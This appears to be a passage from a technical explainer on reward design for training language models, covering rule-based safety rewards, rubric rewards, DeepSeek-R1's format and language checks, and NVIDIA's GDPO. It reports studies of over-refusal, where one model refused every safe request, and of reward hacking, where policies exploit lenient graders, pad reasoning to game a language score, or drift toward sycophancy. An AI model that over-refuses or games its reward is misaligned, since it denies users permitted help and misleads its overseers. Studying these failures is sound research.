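| Hard refusal | Write malware | A short apology and a statement of inability to help, with nothing added | 20 |
| Soft refusal | Describe a method of suicide | An apology that acknowledges the user's feelings, gentle encouragement to seek help, and no method | 23 |
| Comply | Classify a hateful text, or answer an ordinary question | A complete answer | 18 |

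Mu and colleagues break these ideals down into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticizes the user's request" and "contains disallowed content". They found that language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy.

A language model called the grader receives the response, a proposition and a few worked examples, and answers yes or no to whether the proposition is true of the response. The reward uses the probability of a yes, so a borderline apology might count as 0.6. The grader was trained only to be helpful, with no safety training, which made it more precise at recognising disallowed content.

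Five more features combine the propositions into classes: ideal, acceptable but poor in style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. The program multiplies the probabilities of each class's propositions, then rescales the five products to sum to 1, which gives the probability of each class.

The researchers labelled 518 responses themselves and revised the grader's instructions until its answers matched their labels well. The largest grader averaged 93.6 percent accuracy. Its lowest accuracy was 82.9 percent, for judging whether a response fully complied with the request.

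### Fitting the weights to a ranking

For a prompt $p$ and response $c$, the total reward is again a weighted sum:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

where the main reward $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and the signals $\phi_i$ are the features.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues needed responses whose correct order they already knew. They took about 6,700 safety-related prompts and had a language model write four responses to each. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one response with the forbidden content. Automatic filters checked that each response had the intended traits. The fit then minimises a hinge loss over pairs in which response $c_a$ should rank above $c_b$:

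$$\mathcal L(w)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb D|}\sum_{(p,c_a,c_b)\in\mathbb D}\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big).$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response leads by at least one point.

This invented example is small enough to solve by hand. The prompt asks for malware. Response A is a clean refusal, B is a refusal that scolds the user, and C is working code. The two features are the probability $J$ that the response is judgmental and the probability $D$ that it contains disallowed content.

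| Response | Helpfulness score | $J$ | $D$ | Total with $w_J=-2$, $w_D=-4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean refusal | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: scolding refusal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| C: working malware | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1 | −2 |

The helpfulness scores put the three in exactly the wrong order. The terms inside the hinge loss are

- for A over B, $1.6+0.8w_J$
- for B over C, $2.4-0.8w_J+w_D$
- for A over C, $3.0+w_D$.

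The first falls to zero at $w_J=-2$. The second then becomes $4+w_D$ and requires $w_D=-4$, which also satisfies the third. Without a penalty for scolding, $w_D=-2.4$ would have been enough to keep B ahead of C. Penalizing the scolding refusal lowers its reward relative to the malware, so the penalty on disallowed content has to grow too. A designer who sets the weights one at a time could easily miss this interaction.

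The real fit has at most 23 features per response type and takes a few minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. The developers also trained the model to imitate the ideal responses before reinforcement learning.

PPO's critic has to infer which sentence was judgmental. This matters little for hard refusals because they are short. "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request" is about a dozen tokens long, and in the toy model of the forbidden phrase, a 12-token response would need 38 samples instead of 1,393. A scolding remark is harder to locate inside a long, otherwise useful answer.

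### Results against human safety data

Mu and colleagues compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. The first was trained only on helpfulness data. The second was also trained on human safety ratings of the same prompts, from annotators who had worked with similar instructions for months. The third used the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model produced them.

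| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

"Not unsafe" is the share of responses without disallowed content, and "not over-refusing" is the share of safe requests that the model didn't refuse. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$. The rule-based model had the best F1 because it did well on both measures, but it was less safe than the model trained on human data, which produced no unsafe responses in this test.

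F1 weights the two kinds of failure about equally. Compared with the model trained on human data, the rule-based model has 2.7 points more unsafe output and 12.3 points less over-refusal. A developer who considers a point of unsafe output more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of over-refusal should therefore prefer the model trained on human data.

Only 70 of the 353 prompts in the human evaluation required a hard refusal. A larger automatic test used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified as safe 95.2 percent of the rule-based model's responses, 98.8 percent of the human-data model's and 85.7 percent of the helpfulness-only model's. By this measure, the rule-based model failed about four times as often as the human-data model.

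Part of the gap may come from the automatic labels that determined which rules applied to each prompt in the rule-based runs. Human annotators agreed with only 85 percent of the labels that marked a prompt as safe to answer. For some of the other 15 percent, the reward may have favoured an answer where the annotators wanted a refusal.

The two safety-trained models ranked in the same order on OpenAI's internal automatic test, with F1 scores of 94.4 and 91.1, and the helpfulness-only model fell between them at 92.1. The test uses the same propositions as the training reward, so the grader's mistakes could affect both. The three models scored about the same on four tests of general ability, including knowledge and reasoning.

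### What the added signal contributed

Mu and colleagues ran their ablations, which change or remove one part of a method at a time, on a smaller policy that took about 0.5 percent as much computation to train.

| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Human safety data, cut to 518 responses | 94.9% | 71.5% | 1.2% |
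| Rule-based reward | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rule-based reward without the helpfulness score on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Rule-based reward without ideal responses to imitate | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| Ideal responses to imitate, no rule-based reward | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Rule-based reward added to the human-data reward model | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |

(The paper's appendix has the first two column headings the other way round, which contradicts the main text's account of these runs.)

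Imitating ideal responses made the model somewhat safer, but without the rule-based reward, the ideal refusal style disappeared after PPO. Removing the helpfulness score on safety prompts did little harm, probably because the propositions for safe requests already include whether the response is helpful.

In the last row, the signal corrected an over-cautious reward model. The share of safe requests answered rose by 16 points, while safety fell by 3 points. Mu and colleagues also tried the signal on a reward model trained on outdated safety data, where it reduced over-refusals by about 10 points and improved safety.

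Training on a higher proportion of requests that call for refusal made the model safer but more prone to refuse. Soft refusals were poor in style at first because training included only about one prompt calling for them for every four safe prompts. Adding enough of these prompts to roughly match the number of safe ones improved the style without harming the other measures.

### What a ranking can and can't predict

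Before starting reinforcement learning, the developers can test the fitted reward on prompts not used to fit it. They measure its error rate as the share of comparisons in which a flawed response scores higher than the ideal one. This test takes little compute and reveals missing features, bad weights and a grader that is too weak.

| Grader size | Accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, safe requests |
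|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Larger graders made fewer ranking errors, and the models trained with them refused fewer safe requests. But refusal style got worse as the grader grew from the smallest size, and recovered only with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that the smallest graders mainly rewarded refusing, so the model learned to refuse well, while mid-sized graders taught it to refuse less often but couldn't judge style. The decline in style couldn't be predicted from the error rate for hard refusals, which fell at every step.

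A ranking also leaves out how far apart the scores are. Multiplying both weights in the malware example by ten would leave the order unchanged but widen the gap between A and C from 2 points to 38. Mu and colleagues tested a similar change. They set scores for the five classes by hand, from 1 for ideal to −1 for disallowed, then multiplied them by ten. The share of hard refusals in the ideal style was 2.9 percent with the smaller scores and 67.5 percent with the larger ones. Part of that difference could still come from ranking, since the helpfulness score may have outweighed the smaller scores and reversed the order of some pairs.

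*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a model arbitrarily slowly, if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the model is likely to write. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance over those responses, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum 10 times longer. The hinge loss offers some protection because it penalizes gaps of less than one point between better and worse responses, but it applies only to the synthetic responses, which another model wrote on request.

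In OpenAI's baseline, a mismatch between the comparison data and the policy's responses led to needless refusals. After the first PPO run on human safety data, the model refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among their low-rated responses, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. A held-out part of the same data would have had the same gap, so high ranking accuracy on it would not have ruled out the problem. The team found the problem only after PPO and fixed it by manually adding refusals to the comparisons. The results above come from the corrected model.

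Later experiments found the same weakness in general-purpose reward models. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that performed about equally well on standard ranking benchmarks. A policy trained with one kept improving, while the same starting policy trained with the other collapsed, even though the reward rose steadily in both runs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking errors are harmless or even help training, and proposes an accuracy measure that weights errors by how much harm they do. This measure usually predicts the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

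### From safety rules to rubrics

Mu and colleagues expected their method to work better on tasks with clear rules than on subjective ones such as essay writing. Developers have since extended the approach to open-ended questions by writing a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt for medical and scientific questions, and set the weights by hand, from 1.0 for essential criteria to 0.3 for optional ones. Using a weighted sum of the criteria as the reward worked, but they got better results by giving a judge model the criteria and asking it for one overall rating. They thought fixed weights might be brittle and left learned weights to future work.

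Others have automated the choice of rules or weights. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) used a reasoning model to extract rules from pairs of responses in which one was preferred. It multiplied the share of rules a response satisfied by 10, subtracted 7.5, and added the result to a reward model's score. Subtracting 7.5 had no effect because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. After an adjustment for length, the trained model won 21.6 percent of comparisons against GPT-4, compared with 16.8 percent for the best baseline.

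Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, also fitted weights, but on a much larger scale, using 89 criteria from the document that describes how Anthropic's Claude should behave. One advantage of a linear reward is that people can read its weights. In the version fitted to one model's rankings, the weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward encouraged telling users what they wanted to hear, even though the source document discourages it. Penalizing sycophancy instead made the trained models much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. However, Gaebler and colleagues trained on the best-scoring responses from a fixed pool, and did not establish what would happen under reinforcement learning, where the policy can find new ways to score well.

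Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with GRPO on medical and scientific rubrics, using either a weak or a strong grader, and had three leading models recheck the results. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training grader that all three models rejected.

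| Grader used in training | Agreement with the judges before training | Newly credited criteria rejected by all three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical questions | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, scientific questions | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medical questions | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, scientific questions | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The grader often gave credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, or inferred a claim the response never made. A grader that is right 83 percent of the time on the starting model's responses can therefore be wrong about most of the additional credit the policy gains in training. The strong grader was right 92 percent of the time, which is close to the accuracy OpenAI measured for its own grader, also on a fixed set of responses.

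Even with the strong grader, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers were less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics largely left out accuracy and concision. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on exploiting any one of them. Every response to the same prompt is scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the scores comparable.

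## Format and language checks in DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's method needs a language model to grade every response. When DeepSeek trained its models to reason, it used rules that a short program can apply instead of learned graders. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model, which has only been trained to predict text. For R1, it added example conversations, further training stages and a reward for reasoning in one language. Some later researchers tried leaving out the format reward, and others the check on the answer.

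### R1-Zero's two rewards

The prompt told R1-Zero to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. For a mathematics problem, the accuracy check compared the final answer with the known solution, and the model had to give that answer in a set form, such as inside a box. For a programming problem, the check ran the code on test cases. The format check rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in the right tags, which made the reasoning easier to find and study. The two rewards had equal weight:

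$$R=R_{\text{accuracy}}+R_{\text{format}}.$$

Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. In large-scale training, policies tend to find and exploit the reward models' errors, and retraining the reward models takes computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek did use a learned model to score R1's helpfulness on general requests, and it observed the first problem there, as the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming contests fell. It therefore confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. This is good evidence against optimising a helpfulness score for long,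 but it doesn't show whether a reward model built to judge mathematical solutions would have the same problem.

Early in training, equal weights can give a right answer and a wrong one the same total reward. In the earlier example of four responses about primes, A and B were correct, and A and C had the right format. Their totals are A 2, B 1, C 1 and D 0, so B and C both get an advantage of zero, and the update doesn't favour B's right answer over C's wrong one. NVIDIA researchers later studied this kind of interference between rewards. Once every response has the tags, the format reward is the same for the whole group and cancels out of the advantages.

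### Keeping the reasoning in one language

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. Its base model had learned from text in both languages, and the accuracy check took no account of the language of the reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of conversational examples, then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

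$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}.$$

During DeepSeek-R1's training, a program calculated the fraction of words in the chain of reasoning that were in the target language. It added this fraction directly to the rest of the reward, on both reasoning and general prompts. The program had to classify each word to calculate the fraction, so it located every foreign word, but the reward included only the fraction and not those locations.

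The fraction of words in the target language can't exceed 1, whereas a bonus for each word would keep growing with length. The fraction also separates responses that all contain some foreign words, which a yes/no flag would not. But a policy can raise the fraction by padding the chain of thought with target-language words. Fifty Chinese words in an otherwise English chain of 1,000 words give 0.95, and the same fifty in a chain of 2,000 words give 0.975.

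If each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1, a correct, tagged response with all its reasoning in the wrong language scores 2, the same as an incorrect, tagged response in the right language. Language scores usually differ by less than that, but group normalisation can enlarge the differences, as it did with the format bonus. If four responses are all correct and tagged, with language scores of 1.00, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Groups in which every response is correct and tagged become more common as the model gets better at the problems.

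DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that mixed languages during reinforcement learning. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted the drop in coding performance because people prefer reasoning they can read. The experiment covered only one small model, and it measured language consistency rather than how easily people could follow the text.

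### Training without checking the answer

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, left out the accuracy reward. In one set of runs, they used SymPy to check whether a response's mathematical content had a valid form. The response earned 1 if it did, even if the answer was wrong, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a reward of 1 for matching the known answer, using GRPO with eight responses per problem and a limit of 3,072 tokens.

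With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics, the two rewards worked equally well for about the first 15 steps. Those steps brought more than 85 percent of the total improvement. The format-only run then barely improved through step 100.

Part of the stall comes from GRPO, which makes no update when every response in a group passes the format check. In a separate test on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, format-only training raised the share of responses with a valid format from 87.3 to 96.3 percent. At the higher rate, all eight responses in a group would pass at least 74 percent of the time ($0.963^8$). In the remaining groups, the reward still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

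To get past the stall, Xin and colleagues added a length reward. Let $x$ be the response's length as a fraction of the limit. With their default setting, the length reward is

$$\ell(x)=\begin{cases}1-(1-2x)^2, & x\le \tfrac12\\[2pt] 1-2(2x-1)^2, & x>\tfrac12,\end{cases}$$

which rises from 0 to 1 at half the limit and falls to −1 at the limit. A response in valid format receives $1+\ell(x)$. One in invalid format receives $\min(0,\ell(x))$, so a good length earns it nothing. This is a form of gating, in which one reward counts only if another condition is met.

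The reward has to peak at a suitable length. Peaks between 0.4 and 0.8 of the length limit all worked about equally well. With the peak at a tenth of the limit, responses kept shrinking and accuracy eventually declined. When the reward simply grew with length, 52.9 percent of responses were cut off at the limit by step 54, and accuracy fell sharply. Even the default version sometimes led the model to repeat phrases to reach a rewarded length.

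The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, another American competition. The last column compares the gains from the format reward and the correctness reward.

| Starting model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length | Format-only gain as a share of correctness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 87% |
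| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 101% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 58% |
| Mathstral-7B (from Mistral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 44% |

Xin and colleagues emphasise that training on format and length together reached 92 to 107 percent of the scores from correctness training. Those scores include what each model could already do before training. If only the improvement is counted, the range is wider, from 78 percent for the largest Qwen model to 123 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one. The 7-billion-parameter model's lead over correctness training is also uncertain, because AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the model answered each one once. Two extra correct answers there account for more than half of the 3.8-point difference.

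*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, notes that random and even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for models such as Qwen2.5-Math. A large gain from a format reward on these models therefore doesn't show that format was a good substitute for correctness. One proposed explanation for the random-reward results is a bias from GRPO's clipping. Xin and colleagues switched clipping off, and the combined format and length reward still reached 55.0. On three benchmarks that the 7-billion-parameter model was unlikely to have seen, format-only training raised its average from 5.2 to 14.6, compared with 16.3 for the correctness reward, so memorised test answers probably don't explain the gain. But on the two models from the Llama and Mistral families, the format reward delivered only about half as much as the correctness reward.

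### Could the model already find the answers?

Xin and colleagues conclude that this training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. A narrower claim is that the model could already find the answers and was only learning to present them. Their separate test on MATH500, which used randomly sampled responses, lets us check this narrower claim. The last column assumes that every answer counted as correct was also in valid format.

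| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Valid format | Correct | Correct among valid responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Format reward | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Correctness reward | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| Imitating its own well-formatted responses | 95.0% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 88.7% | 51.3% | 57.8% |

If the extra valid responses had been right as often as the starting model's valid responses, better formatting alone would have raised accuracy from 61.7 to 68.1 percent. That is 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained with the format reward, or about three quarters. By the same calculation, formatting would account for only 5.4 of the 12.3 points gained with the correctness reward, so correctness training also made the answers themselves better.

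The imitation runs support the same conclusion. Training the model on its own responses, chosen only for their format, worked about as well as reinforcement learning with the format reward, but training it on correct solutions it had not written made it worse.

The improvement in the answers could still come from existing ability, if training made the model choose a good method more often. To test this, the researchers drew 64 responses to each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them was right. On MATH500, the starting model solved 94.0 percent of the problems, the format-trained model 94.0 percent and the correctness-trained model 94.4 percent. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, they solved 19, 20 and 22 (63.3, 66.7 and 73.3 percent). The correctness reward may have added something on the hardest problems, but a difference of three problems is too small to tell. The measure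 also counts lucky guesses as solved problems.

The size of the effect depends on how the starting model generates text. On MATH500, the starting model scored 50.8 percent when it always chose the most probable token, and the apparent gain from format training was about 22 points. When it sampled, it scored 61.7 percent, and the apparent gain was 8.4 points. These runs lasted around 100 steps, about a hundredth as many as R1-Zero's, so they provide little evidence about what a model can learn in longer training. Xin and colleagues expect limited gains if the base model is weak at the task.

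### The format check inside the answer checker

The correctness run in the table had no format reward, yet the share of responses in valid format rose from 87.3 to 95.0 percent, almost as high as with a reward for format alone. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of R1 reproductions, reports a similar result from Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open reproduction of R1-Zero's training. Its developers found that their models quickly learned the required layout from accuracy rewards and a well-designed prompt, and they warned that an explicit format reward could encourage reward hacking. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 percent on AIME 2024, against 47.0 for a model that DeepSeek trained from the same base by the R1-Zero method. The two training methods differ in other ways, but leaving out the format reward did no obvious harm.

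This works because an answer checker can only reward an answer it can read. If a response gives the right number in the middle of a sentence and the program looks for a box, the response scores 0. Let $f$ be the probability that the checker can read the answer, and $c$ the probability that a readable answer is right. The expected accuracy reward and its gradient are

$$J=fc,\qquad \nabla J=c\,\nabla f+f\,\nabla c.$$

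The first term of the gradient acts as a hidden format reward with strength $c$, so the model learns the format well from problems it can often solve and hardly at all from problems it almost never solves. Adding an explicit format reward with weight $w$ changes the gradient to $(c+w)\nabla f+f\nabla c$. If 15 percent of readable answers are right ($c=0.15$) and $w=1$, the push towards a readable format rises from 0.15 to 1.15, nearly eight times as strong before group normalisation.

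The prompt matters because training can only reinforce what the model writes. If the prompt doesn't mention the box and the model never uses one, every response scores 0 and the group produces no update. If the prompt asks for the box, some responses contain answers the checker can read and reward from the start.

The accuracy reward implicitly checks only the formatting that the checker needs to read the answer. A program that reads a boxed answer doesn't need tags around the reasoning, so the accuracy reward alone might not have taught R1-Zero to use the tags that its explicit format reward covered. The checker also doesn't need the reasoning to be in one language, and DeepSeek found that language consistency got worse without a reward for it.

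*Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, says the purpose of format rewards is to make it possible to extract and verify answers reliably. Developers can make the hidden format check explicit or loosen it. *ConsistRM* (2026), a method for training models that judge other models' responses, makes it explicit by computing the other rewards only if a response passes the format check. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, loosens it. Exact rules check the answer first. If the result is inconclusive, perhaps because the answer uses another name for the same person or an unusual layout, a language model judges it. This accepts correct answers that a strict program would reject, but makes the reward less stable.

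### What later training reports kept

DeepSeek's later reports emphasize length and language more than format. For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward, but no separate format reward. For general tasks, a language model grades each response against a rubric for that prompt. DeepSeek reduced the length penalty for V3.2-Speciale, a version intended for extended reasoning.

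V3.2's version of GRPO also does not divide by the standard deviation. Without that step, the four language scores in the earlier example would, at full weight, give advantages between −0.03 and +0.03 instead of −1.34 and +1.34.

DeepSeek found that a change to sampling also helped preserve language consistency during training. Developers often exclude the least probable tokens before sampling the next one. DeepSeek recorded which tokens it excluded while generating each response and excluded the same ones when computing the update. Doing both probably helped because a stray word in another language is often among the improbable tokens. This restriction applies at each token, whereas the language reward scores the whole chain of reasoning once it is complete.

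*DeepSeek V4* (April 2026) describes separate specialist models for different subjects, trained with a modified version of the V3.2 process. The length penalty varies with the level of reasoning effort, and tags still separate the reasoning from the answer. Rule-based checks score tasks that are easy to verify. The report mentions no separate reward for format or language, though the language reward may have carried over from V3.2.

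DeepSeek combined the specialists using on-policy distillation, which replaced the final round of reinforcement learning. The final model writes its own responses and, at every token, learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists assign across the whole vocabulary. If a specialist has learned to close its tags or stay in English, the final model can learn to do the same at the tokens where it matters, without a score for the whole response. In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, a smaller model with larger-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says it used the same sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation "without algorithmic modifications", and mainly changed the training data.

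## NVIDIA's study of format, length and correctness rewards

DeepSeek added R1-Zero's accuracy and format rewards before normalising the total within each group. In NVIDIA's study *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed that normalising after adding loses information. They proposed normalising each reward before adding them, and tested the change on tool calling, mathematics and programming. Other teams soon adopted the method, found cases where it fails, and began adjusting the reward weights during training.

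### What normalising the total hides

Suppose a policy writes two responses to each prompt, and each response can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. The responses score 0 and 1 on one prompt, and 0 and 2 on another. Dividing by the standard deviation (which Liu and colleagues compute with $G-1$) removes the size of the gap, so both pairs get advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. A response that met both requirements is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one that met only one.

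Information also disappears within a group. In the example about primes, for instance, B's right answer without tags tied with C's wrong answer with tags. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that such ties occur with any number of rewards.

### A penalty whose size makes no difference

The loss is more serious for a rare penalty. Suppose that all eight responses to a prompt are correct and earn 1 point each, but a safety detector fires on one of them and subtracts a penalty $p$. The mean reward is $1-p/8$, so the flagged response is $7p/8$ below it, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt7\,p/8$. The advantage of the flagged response is

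$$A_{\text{flagged}}=\frac{-7p/8}{\sqrt7\,p/8}=-\sqrt7\approx-2.65.$$

The penalty cancels out, as the weight of the format bonus did when all four answers about primes were wrong.

| Penalty | Advantage of the flagged response | Advantage without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | −0.875 |
| 0.1 | −2.65 | −0.0875 |
| 0.01 | −2.65 | −0.00875 |

A designer might choose a penalty of 0.01 because the detector is unreliable, but on this prompt the policy gets the same update as with a penalty of 1, apart from a slight difference at the smallest penalties caused by the tiny constant in the denominator. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the general formula for two-valued rewards. It also proves that the strength of the whole group's update equals the standard deviation of the yes/no verdicts, which is 0.33 for one flag among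 eight and 0.5 for an even split. One flag among eight therefore produces an update about two thirds as strong as an even split between right and wrong answers, however small the penalty.

The size of the penalty matters again once correctness varies. If only four of the eight responses are correct and the detector flags one of them, that response has an advantage of +0.84 with a penalty of 0.1 and −0.77 with a penalty of 1. A penalty of 0.1 therefore strongly discourages the violation on an easy prompt but hardly affects the update on a harder one.

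Length penalties have a similar problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers groups in which nearly every response is correct, for instance 15 out of 16. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so correct responses of above-average length can get negative advantages, and training then discourages them. The paper suggests choosing a penalty small enough that a correct response of average length keeps an advantage of at least zero, though this can still fail when all 16 responses are correct.

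### Normalising each signal separately

NVIDIA's method is called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO. For response $i$ and signal $k$, it computes

$$A_{k,i}=\frac{s_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad A_i=\sum_k w_kA_{k,i},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}+\delta}.$$

It first normalises each signal within the group, using that signal's own mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. It then multiplies each result by the designer's weight for that signal and adds them up. Finally, it normalises the sums over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the advantages from growing as designers add signals. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

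This is what GDPO does to the two-response example, before the batch step:

| Totals of the two responses | Advantages when the total is normalised | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

A response that beats the other on both signals now gets twice the push.

GDPO also restores the weight of the safety penalty. Correctness is the same for all eight responses, so it contributes zero, while the flag contributes −2.65 times its weight, or −0.265 at a weight of 0.1. The batch step rescales every advantage by the same factor, so the flag stays weak relative to signals on other prompts. This works only if the designer applies the weight after normalising. If the detector output −0.1 instead of −1, the first step would remove the difference, just as before.

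GDPO still leaves some ties. In the example about primes, correctness and format each succeed in two of the four responses, so B gets +1 and −1, C gets −1 and +1, and both still total zero. Liu and colleagues say GDPO would give non-zero advantages in a group of three where two responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Each reward gives non-zero values when normalised separately, but the two sets of values are exact opposites, so they cancel when the rewards have equal weights.

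When one signal succeeds more often than the other, GDPO does break the tie, though not always as a designer would want. Suppose that D, whose answer is wrong, also has the right format. A's total is 2 and the other three score 1, so normalising the total gives B, C and D −0.58 each. GDPO gives −0.73 to B and −0.42 to C and D. B's answer is right, yet it now ranks below two wrong answers, because it was the only response to miss the format and normalisation magnifies rare failures. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by $G$.)

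### Tool calling

In the first experiment, the policy learned to call external software and had to put its reasoning, tool calls and reply inside separate tags. The format reward was 1 if all required parts appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched a reference. Liu and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt, and averaged the results over five runs. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

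| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO on the summed reward | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | The same, without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO on the summed reward | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO gained 2.6 points of accuracy on the smaller model and 1.7 points on the larger one. Its lead on format was only 0.6 points on the larger model.

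Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also preserves the size of each gap and penalty, but in this experiment the policy never learned the format. This is probably because correctness covered six points and format only one, so format differences were usually small next to differences in correctness. Dividing by the standard deviation gives format a full-strength update whenever the responses in a group are equally correct. The same amplification that cancels a designer's weight may therefore be how the other GRPO models learned to use the tags. However, the 0 percent result comes from one small model, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also leaves out the division.

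### Length against correctness in mathematics

The second experiment used two competing rewards. A response to a math problem earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained two small DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for up to 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem.

The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward, because a model can write less without getting better at mathematics. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but more under GDPO. Under GRPO, it started to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew sharply.

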